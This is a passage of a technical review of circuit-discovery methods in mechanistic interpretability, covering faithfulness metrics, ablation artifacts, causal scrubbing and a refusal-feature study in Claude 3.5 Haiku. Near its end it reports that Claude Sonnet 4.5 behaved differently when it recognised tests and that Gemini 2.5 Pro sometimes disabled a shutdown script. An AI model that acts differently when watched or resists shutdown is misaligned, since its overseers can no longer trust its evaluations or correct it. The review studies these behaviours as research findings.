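Exact patching did worse than its approximation on Qwen. It was run on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing many edges at once. Node rankings usually did badly, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, which makes small node circuits hard to build. One exception was the multiple-choice task on Llama, where a node version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge version.

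*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition on the benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable contributions. By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, the method that learns a single ordering of all components, led the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues report that its lead on individual pairs ranged from 46 to 343 per cent.

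### Why a high score can mislead

An average of 5.6 is strange for a measure of how well circuits reproduce a model, since circuits that matched the model at every size would score only about 1. Arora and colleagues, whose own method benefits from CPR, point out two flaws in it.

The logit difference has no upper limit, so a circuit that favours the right answer five times as strongly as the model does has a faithfulness of 5. A high value at one circuit size can then offset a low value at another. The leaderboard also has a column that maps each result to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, which stops one huge value from dominating the average. A higher CPR still gives a higher score, so circuits are still rewarded for exceeding the model.

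The other flaw is that large circuits account for nearly all of the area. The sizes rise in roughly equal ratios (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent), but CPR weights each gap between sizes by its width in percentage points. The gap between 50 and 100 per cent therefore gets half of the total weight, while all the gaps below 1 per cent get less than a hundredth. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over that last gap, from 50 to 100 per cent.

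*Compactness*, the measure that Arora and colleagues propose instead, changes both things. At each size it takes the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer, so being extremely confident earns nothing extra. It then averages these shares over the logarithm of circuit size:

compactness = Σᵢ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) · (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 / (log kₙ − log k₁),

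where kᵢ is the number of components at size i and aᵢ the share of prompts. On the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits of 0.1 to 1 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent and 10 to 100 per cent each count for a third.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest a similar fix, the *circuit recognition score*. It still uses faithfulness but caps it at 1 and averages on a logarithmic scale.

To compare the four measures, imagine an early ranking whose circuits match the model at every size. A late ranking has a faithfulness of 0 up to 5 per cent of the edges, 3 at 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and 1 for the full model. Suppose also that the late ranking's circuits get every prompt wrong up to 5 per cent and every prompt right from 10 per cent on:

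| Measure | Early ranking | Late ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| Compactness (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Circuit recognition score (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The late ranking scores better only on CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a milder case in practice, for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits on, while the other recovered nothing until circuit size reached about 1 per cent and then overshot. The late ranking scored higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, but the early one had the higher circuit recognition score, 0.76 to 0.59. The late ranking also did slightly better on CMD, so penalising overshoot isn't enough if large circuits still dominate the score.

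In October 2026 they examined Matryoshka Attribution's published node circuits on the benchmark's public test prompts and found that most of its CPR advantage over their own JuntaLearner came from faithfulness above 1. They summed 1 − CMD over the 12 pairs, so perfect circuits would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1, and Matryoshka Attribution, the leaderboard's top method, scored 1.0. Its average CMD was therefore about 0.92, worse than the roughly 0.7 that random edge rankings had scored in 2025. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since Arora and colleagues had trained Matryoshka Attribution to maximize the logit difference, not to match the model's.

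Overshoot explains only part of the method's lead. Its faithfulness also rose earlier than JuntaLearner's on these 12 pairs, which gave it the better circuit recognition score. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead of integrated gradients on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat.

Compactness also has limitations. A component that shifts the logits without changing the top answer adds nothing to the compactness score, though the shift would show up in the logit difference. A circuit that is far more confident than the model also gets a perfect score as long as its answers are right, so measuring how closely a circuit follows the model still requires CMD or KL divergence as well.

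## Whether a found circuit is the model's own mechanism

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the computation the model normally performs. Most tests of a circuit replace everything outside it with other values, so they measure how the circuit behaves in an altered model. The result depends on the replacement values, the edges the test keeps, and the prompts the researchers chose.

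### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for their indirect-object circuit. Write F for the average task metric, M for the model, C for the circuit, and K for any set of components in the circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every K.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit there is some K, not containing v, for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large.

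The OR gate from earlier, which outputs 1 if either head x or head y is active, shows why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit with only x gives the same result as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. If x is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 but the model still outputs 1, so the circuit is not complete. A circuit with both heads is complete. Removing y from it changes nothing while x is there, but once x has been removed (K = {x}), removing y lowers the result from 1 to 0, so y passes the minimality test.

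A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so nobody checks them all. Many later studies use simpler measures. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, measure minimality as the share of edges that a circuit keeps, and necessity as the model's accuracy without the circuit.

How small a circuit can be also depends on how faithful it has to be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 Small further and searched it for indirect-object circuits with EAP-IG. A faithfulness of 0.85 required 1,000 edges, 0.90 required 4,000, and 0.95 required 16,000, about half the graph. In a copy trained to resist small disturbances of its input, 1,000 edges were enough for 0.90 and 2,000 for 0.95. The sizes come from a coarse grid, but the differences are much larger than the grid's coarseness could explain.

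### One circuit, three replacements

Suppose a model has three components. On the clean prompt A puts out 1, B puts out 2 and C puts out 0.5. On the corrupted prompt they put out 0, 1 and 0. The model computes

logit difference = A · B + C,

which is 2.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Transformers contain many such products, since an attention head multiplies attention weights by values. If half the dataset is clean and half corrupted, the averages are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.25. Two circuits of one component each then give these results on the clean prompt:

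| Replacement for the other components | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only C |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the corrupted prompt | 1 × 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Mean | 1 × 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 |
| Zero | 1 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

With resampled or mean values, the circuit with A comes closer to the model's 2.5, but with zeros the circuit with C comes closer. Yet A matters more in the intact model, where corrupting it lowers the 2.5 by 2 and corrupting C lowers it by only 0.5.

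*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gave the first systematic warning about this problem. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of search methods. In an example from the paper's software library, CircuitKIT, a GPT-2 Small circuit for the indirect-object task contained 46 of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers. It scored 0.97 when the rest of the model received corrupted values and 0.33 when the test removed the rest.

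### Context distortion and misranking

In the example, zeroing B spoils A's contribution even though A is unchanged. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this *context distortion*, meaning that the components in the circuit compute as usual, but on inputs they would not receive in the intact model. They asked how often this gives the worse of two equal-sized circuits the better faithfulness score.

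They gave each circuit two scores. F is its average KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better. Q is the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, Q is the share of valid years.) F *misranks* a better circuit B and a worse circuit W when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

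In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited known circuits instead of using a search method. The circuits covered four tasks in ordinary language models and ten tasks from InterpBench. Each edit replaced between one component and three quarters of the circuit's components with components from outside it. With resampled values, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of the pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. With zeros, it misranked 53.4 per cent of the pairs on Greater-Than. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher gave valid years 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the one it ranked lower.

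In the second experiment, the candidates came from four search methods, including a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks edges. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task and made every circuit the same size as the known one. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same method on the four language-model tasks. The average loss in Q among the misranked pairs, in percentage points, is in brackets:

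| Search method | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The 13.2 to 24.4 per cent in the first column is the most important result, because resampling is common practice and F and Q both use it there. But the losses in that column are small. Each circuit was tested on 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacement values. On a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one or two points is three to six answers out of 300, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. The two scores also measure different things, since a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer and a large one can leave it unchanged.

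Changing the metric didn't help. With resampled values, the logit difference misranked 16.4 per cent of pairs and the probability difference 17.6 per cent. Across all three kinds of replacement, these two metrics and KL divergence all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of those the loss was at least five points.

To test whether context distortion causes the reversals, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the reversal also appeared on held-out prompts. They kept both circuits unchanged and restored the intact model's signals on some of the edges outside them. In the three-component example, restoring B to 2 under zero ablation raises the circuit with A from 0 to 2 and leaves the circuit with C at 0.5, which corrects the ranking.

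The researchers tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and counted a success only if the same restoration also corrected the ranking on held-out prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the possible places was enough, typically the inputs of a single component.

This is good evidence that the context can determine which circuit looks better, but weaker evidence about how often context is the main cause, because a close ranking could flip in any of the 50 attempts. Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit would not have computed. If A works only after B is restored, B may be part of the mechanism or may only provide conditions that A needs.

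The measure Q has a similar weakness. It is also an ablation test, and resampling the values outside the circuit distorts the context in which the circuit runs. A circuit can therefore do well on Q and still differ from the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that faithfulness can fail to pick the circuit that behaves more like the model.

### Edges that the search did not select

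Some tests keep more of the model than the search selected. In an *edge-level* test, only the selected edges carry clean values. In a *source-level* test, a component with one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 of them: 396 to the inputs of later heads, twelve to MLP layers and one to the logits. If a search selected only one of these edges, a source-level test would also keep the other 408.

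Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With only the edges that ACDC had selected under all five of their prompt conditions, accuracies were between 0.12 and 0.62. With all the outgoing edges of the same components, they were between 0.51 and 0.99. The difference in accuracy grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

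Keeping whole components is reasonable if the claim is only about which components matter, but the circuit's size should then include the extra edges. When Geng and colleagues converted the InterpBench circuits to edges, they had to keep every outgoing edge to reproduce the original behaviour, which increased one circuit from 30 edges to 587.

### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

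If a circuit describes how a model does a task, most of its parts should be important on most prompts for that task (*consistency*), and removing the circuit should hurt performance on that task more than on others (*specificity*). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both properties on addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

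The study scored every node separately on 1,000 prompts per task and took the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit Cᵢ. The task circuit S contains the nodes that appear in at least half of these. The measures are

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit.

The study measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts per task and used two search methods in five models:

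| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. This is partly due to the choice of nodes. In the two Gemma 2 models, more than 93 per cent of each EAP-IG circuit consisted of MLP blocks. A prompt's circuit has 23 of the model's 234 nodes, and only 26 of those 234 are MLP blocks, so circuits for different tasks could hardly differ.

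Smaller units don't solve the problem, because so few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Sparse-autoencoder features, tested only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Whole components gave one encouraging exception. Removing only the parts of the addition circuit that another task's circuit lacked cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

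High reuse would suggest that a model handles all the prompts in the same way, but a faithful circuit gives no such assurance. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks in one search. One was addition. The other was *entity binding*, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, with the top 5 per cent of edges from EAP-IG, they measured:

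| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, but a single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works on both. This circuit is mostly a combination of the separate ones. Of its edges, 28 per cent are in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. Someone who thought of the mixture as one task could have mistaken this circuit for a single mechanism.

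The same thing can happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with a passive sentence. They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on related ones, in up to three models per task. A circuit *transferred* if its faithfulness was no lower than that of the variant's own circuit, allowing for noise:

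| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret because one circuit may contain the other. Circuits for sequence completion, where a model continues a repeated sequence as induction heads do, transferred every time, so it is relatively safe to assume that induction uses a single circuit, at least for the three match lengths tested.

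### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even on the same prompts, different subgraphs can pass the same tests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs with perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task that share only 4.1 per cent of their combined parts. It uses the term Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis for the assumption that each function has one mechanism, or nearly one, with a special status in the model. The circuit found also depends on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, EAP-IG and relevance patching produced circuits of whole components for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

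Such circuits may be separate mechanisms for reaching the same answer. In the OR gate, for example, a circuit with x and a circuit with y are both faithful but share no heads. Both mechanisms run in the intact model, so either circuit alone is only half of the explanation. Backup components make it plausible that a model has two such mechanisms.

The circuits may also be variants of one mechanism. If the model can pass the same signal along several nearly equivalent edges, a greedy search keeps some and deletes the rest, and slightly different prompts can change which edges it keeps. The differences between circuits would then come from the search.

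Bayat Makou and colleagues found strong support for the second explanation on their copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words are. Their 75 circuits come from five models, each tested on four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three samples of prompts for each condition.

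The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model.

To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that only one condition had selected. These extra edges helped the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly with their own kind of word. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits. The common edges include much of the classic induction circuit. In the largest model, for example,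 all 25 heads with an induction attention pattern belong to the common part.

To check that their test does not always find transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two known routes to the answer. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the answer from the text or recall it from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that, in six of the models, copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the same route overlapped by 0.79, and those for different routes by 0.21. The edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

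A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer between frequency bands. All the evidence is from Pythia models. The circuits also don't distinguish token positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the test detecting it. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard the results as compatible with separate routes inside the model, and write that only removing several circuits in a targeted way could provide specific evidence.

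That test would also help show whether the two indirect-object subgraphs are independent routes. If they are, removing one should leave the behaviour largely intact, and removing both should destroy it. If removing either one destroys it, the intact model needs parts of both. A subgraph might also work only because of the ablation. Geng and colleagues mention earlier work in which an intervention changed a model's output through a normally dormant pathway.

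### Checks before trusting a circuit

CircuitKIT runs six tests, which Seth and colleagues call pillars, because each can catch a different kind of failure:

| Pillar | Test |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Give everything outside the circuit its corrupted values and measure faithfulness |
| Ablation | Replace everything outside with zeros or averages and measure faithfulness |
| Stability | Search again on new samples of prompts and compare the circuits' members and rankings |
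| Robustness | Repeat the patching test on paraphrases, on prompts with an irrelevant sentence, and on other kinds of corruption |
| Baselines | Compare the circuit with random subgraphs of the same size and with the components that have the largest weights |
| Generalisation | Divide faithfulness on a related task by faithfulness on the original one |

For random baselines, CircuitKIT reports

z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores.

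A circuit that scores 3 when random subgraphs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has z = 4.

The EAP-IG circuit for indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B shows why it is useful to run several tests. It had a perfect patching score of 1.00 and good stability, with an average overlap of 0.81 between searches. But its ablation score was only 0.24, and it did just 1.2 times as well as a random subgraph of the same size. The corresponding circuit in Llama 3.2 1B did 7.2 times as well as a random one.

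A random control should also match the types of components in the circuit, since removing ten MLP blocks usually does more damage than removing ten heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used controls that matched the circuits in both the number and type of components. The circuits for Boolean logic were consistent across prompts, but removing them did little more damage than removing the controls.

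The six pillars don't measure whether a found circuit agrees with a known one. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, Seth and colleagues compared the 15 highest-ranked nodes of several methods with 15 heads from the hand-found circuit. EAP-IG found nine of those heads. Contextual decomposition found none because its top 15 nodes were twelve MLP layers and three other heads, though some of the known heads may appear lower in its ranking. Its circuit still scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation. The pillars also don't test what each component does, which is the purpose of methods such as causal scrubbing.

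Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected edges, running the search at least three times, and keeping the edges that most runs select. They advise at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more. They also argue that a difference between two circuits counts as evidence of different mechanisms only if the circuits fail to transfer.

Transfer tests require the researcher to know which prompts to separate. Rai and colleagues tried to find the groups automatically by scoring every edge on each prompt, clustering prompts with similar important edges, and searching for one circuit per cluster. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. On the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, the clusters mostly kept the variants apart. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in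 one variant or the other, compared with two pairs when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so the clusters are best treated as hypotheses for further tests.

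## What the inputs and outputs of a circuit explain

A circuit that passes such tests still shows only which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. An explanation has to support three separate claims, each with its own kind of experiment:

- Where the relevant information enters. Researchers change one detail of the prompt and patch the residual stream position by position.
- Where that information affects the answer. They patch the outputs of single heads and see which ones change the prediction at the last token.
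- What the model computes in between. They have to propose what each part does, then intervene in a way that would expose a wrong proposal.

Fixing the endpoints of a search helps a great deal with the first two claims but much less with the third.

### Three corruptions of one prompt

Heimersheim and Janiak worked through all three questions by hand in 2023, using the four-layer documentation model on which Conmy and colleagues later tested ACDC. The model has attention heads but no MLP layers. Suppose a Python function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last". Its documentation, or *docstring*, describes them in the same order, each on a line that begins with "param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should continue the third "param" with "files". It predicts the right argument on about 75 per cent of such prompts.

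Several methods would give that answer. The model could look up what follows "size" in the definition, count lines and take the third argument, or rule out the names already used. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that it does at least the first two. To isolate the lookup, they added more names to the definition so that counting and elimination would fail. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent, still above the 17 per cent expected by chance.

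They then made three corrupted versions of each prompt and patched the corrupted activations into the clean run. Each version removes one piece of information:

| Words replaced at random | Where the model needs the information, in order | Heads that move it |
|---|---|---|
| "files" in the definition | "files", then the final "param" | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| "load" and "size" in the definition | "size", the comma after it, "files", then the final "param" | 1.4, 2.0, then 3.0 and 3.6 |
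| "load" and "size" in the docstring | "size", then the final "param" | 1.4 |

Heads 3.0 and 3.6, the *argument movers*, copy the answer from the definition to the end of the prompt. They attend to all the argument names in the definition, but about twice as much to the correct one. The other two corruptions suggest that they find it by matching two copies of "size", one at "files" in the definition and one at the final position. In the definition, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files", which then holds the information that "size" came before it. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head, attending from the third "param" to the word that followed the second one, and so brings "size" to the final position. Replacing "load" had little or no effect in either place.

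Patching gives good evidence for the route each piece of information takes. The match between the two copies is inferred from those routes and the attention patterns, and the corruptions cannot reveal every component the match needs. For example, the word "param" is the same in all three versions, so the previous-token head behind the induction step never showed up. Heimersheim and Janiak had to replace the second "param" to find a likely candidate, head 0.2. The choice of replacement also mattered. They once used "arg" and got a confusing result because the model treats "param" specially.

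Another, less noticeable gap is that the three corruptions don't reveal why head 1.4 attends more to "size" than to "load". Both words follow a "param", so plain induction would attend to them equally. Swapping their position embeddings hardly changed this difference, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at those two positions reversed it. Head 0.4 gives all earlier tokens roughly the same score, so the share of its attention on the first token shrinks as the text goes on, and later heads can use that share as a measure of position. None of the corruptions changes this signal, so a researcher could know exactly where "size" enters and where it affects the answer, and still miss head 0.4's role in picking the right line.

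Head 1.4 also shows why it may not be safe to reuse a known head's label. Heimersheim and Janiak tested it on short prompts that begin and end with the same token, with three random words in between. When the repeated token was "param", the head attended to the word after the first "param", as an induction head would. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma and the last few tokens. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", the head seemed inactive.

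As a final check on the docstring circuit, the researchers corrupted everything outside its eight heads, which lowered accuracy from 56 to 42 per cent. Adding three more heads, which they had not studied closely, raised it to 58 per cent, slightly above the full model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that the docstring circuit passes a test of minimality. This is evidence that the circuit's parts are needed, but not that anyone has correctly described what they do.

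### Causal scrubbing and the standard account of induction

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test such descriptions. If a head passes on only whether the subject of a sentence is plural, then replacing its output on "The keys on the cabinet" with its output on "The dogs near the fence" should not change the prediction. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, its replacement output could come from any sentence.

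Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that an explanation permits, working back from the output:

1. Choose a prompt at random and start at the output.
2. For each input that the explanation calls important, draw another prompt that agrees with the current one on whatever this input is supposed to represent.
3. Give the unimportant inputs their values on an unrelated prompt.
4. Repeat from each important input until the search reaches the tokens.

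Under causal scrubbing, the model's average loss should stay the same if the explanation is right and complete. Ordinary resample ablation tests only the claim that certain parts don't matter, while causal scrubbing also tests claims about what the remaining parts represent.

Redwood Research applied this to the two-layer model on which Conmy and colleagues later tested ACDC, with induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 and previous-token head 0.0. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction usually predicts better than word-pair statistics. Giving the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation of these heads therefore has a gap of 0.053 to close:

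share recovered = (0.213 − loss with the swaps) / 0.053.

In the standard account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and their keys come from the token before, by way of the previous-token head. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together, and added to the account wherever it fell short:

| Explanation | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
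|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average contribution of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens instead of one | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Plus exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The second and third rows add routes through transformed copies of the current token and through matches on short phrases, both of which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found with path patching. In "Mr. Dursley … Mrs. Durs", for example, this model splits "Durs" into two tokens, and both match the earlier name.

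The fourth row concerns three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention patterns look complicated, but a first-layer head's only input is token embeddings, so attending to a copy gives the same output as attending to the current token itself. The researchers could therefore treat these heads as if they always attended to the current position. Leaving them and the previous-token head unrestricted recovered 91 per cent, but would have been a vaguer explanation.

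The last row adds cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, the head partly skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Even a crude rule that sorts positions into typical and atypical ones gained three points.

In every row, the combined figure is within two points of the product of the other three. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Small errors in the queries, keys and values therefore compound. An account that was 90 per cent accurate on each would recover only about 73 per cent overall.

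Searching back from heads 1.5 and 1.6 and finding head 0.0 would identify the right components at both ends, and there is a well-known explanation of how they interact. That explanation recovers about a third of the heads' benefit, even on tokens chosen to favour induction.

A high score under causal scrubbing doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. The method cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores components working against the answer, such as negative name movers, because scrambling those components may improve the loss. Causal scrubbing can therefore misrank explanations, just as faithfulness can misrank circuits.

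### A harmful intent and 129 questions

In larger models, the steps between input and output can show which of several plausible explanations is right. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives an example from preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give.

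Here both ends are known. The stated intent enters at the start of the prompt, and the wrong letter comes out at the end. The researchers considered three explanations that fit these facts:

- The harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct.
- The heads that normally select the right answer still do so, and a later component reverses their choice.
- Something stops those heads from attending to the right answer.

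To test the first explanation, the researchers looked at the "correct answer" feature that Haiku's answer-selecting heads normally respond to. The feature was weaker in the harmful context, but it was still stronger on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases. The second explanation failed because the heads no longer reliably attended to the right option. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would not show why their attention had changed.

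The researchers therefore split the heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of query and key features. The usual pair, a need for an answer in the query and "correct answer" in the key, still raised the score of the right option. A second pair now lowered it. Its query feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", is active when the model detects harm and offers the user an alternative. Its key features detect harmful content. At a typical answer-selecting head, this pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, while "refuse and redirect" hardly interacted with "correct answer".

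Suppose the usual pair adds 4 to the right option's score and 1 to the wrong option's. If the harm pair subtracts 3.5 from the right option and 0.2 from the wrong one, the scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and the head attends slightly more to the wrong option. Removing the refusal feature returns the scores to 4 and 1. When the researchers suppressed that feature in Haiku, accuracy rose to 93 per cent, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. This is strong evidence that the harmful context takes effect in the heads' queries. The search for a head's inputs had narrowed three explanations to one, and the prediction based on it was correct.

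The explanation is still incomplete. In the example, removing the harm signal from the right option should also work, since the scores would be 4 and 0.8. In Haiku, suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently help. Strengthening it on the wrong option did, bringing accuracy to 81 per cent, but this required changes in more layers, starting earlier. Several features may carry the harm signal, and the error terms, which represent what the features leave out, also interact with the refusal feature. The study also does not explain how training produced the mechanism. The base model, before it was trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful context.

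### How much explanation is enough

Researchers disagree about whether to close such gaps. Elhage and colleagues made the original case for full reverse engineering in 2021. They argued that if people could read a network as a programmer reads source code, they might explain known safety problems more systematically, discover new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that don't exist yet. A partial explanation of one behaviour offers little help with problems nobody has thought to look for.

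Cammarata argued in October 2026 that this goal is closer than most researchers believe. Part of the evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early test case, were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret, without any change in size or training data. If a network's individual neurons are interpretable, AI agents could run experiments on its circuits directly and at great scale. testingthewaters (2026) welcomes such results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures.

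Buck Shlegeris, who worked on *Causal Scrubbing*, wrote in a later review that the paper's main contribution was negative results and that these had led the team to stop doing interpretability research. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. He recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* took a similar position in December 2025. Its authors include Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, and Nanda, who proposed attribution patching. They had moved away from complete reverse engineering over the previous year, for several reasons:

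- Progress had disappointed them, in their own work and in that of others.
- The behaviours that now matter most involve large models, long chains of reasoning and many steps with tools, which most existing techniques handle badly.
- Backup components make the results of interventions hard to read, and the approximation errors of learned features show no sign of disappearing.
- Partial understanding had already been useful.

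The last reason rests on cases where researchers did not need a circuit to study a model's behaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers took a single direction derived from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt gave shutdown priority.

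Google DeepMind now recommends starting with the simplest method and measuring progress on a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. The team thinks ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, judged by the same kind of results. Researchers have tested most circuit methods on GPT-2 Small, which the team doesn't consider a reliably useful setting because findings there may be quirks of a small model. The multiple-choice study does well by these standards because it concerns a safety-related behaviour in a deployed model, and its explanation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention.

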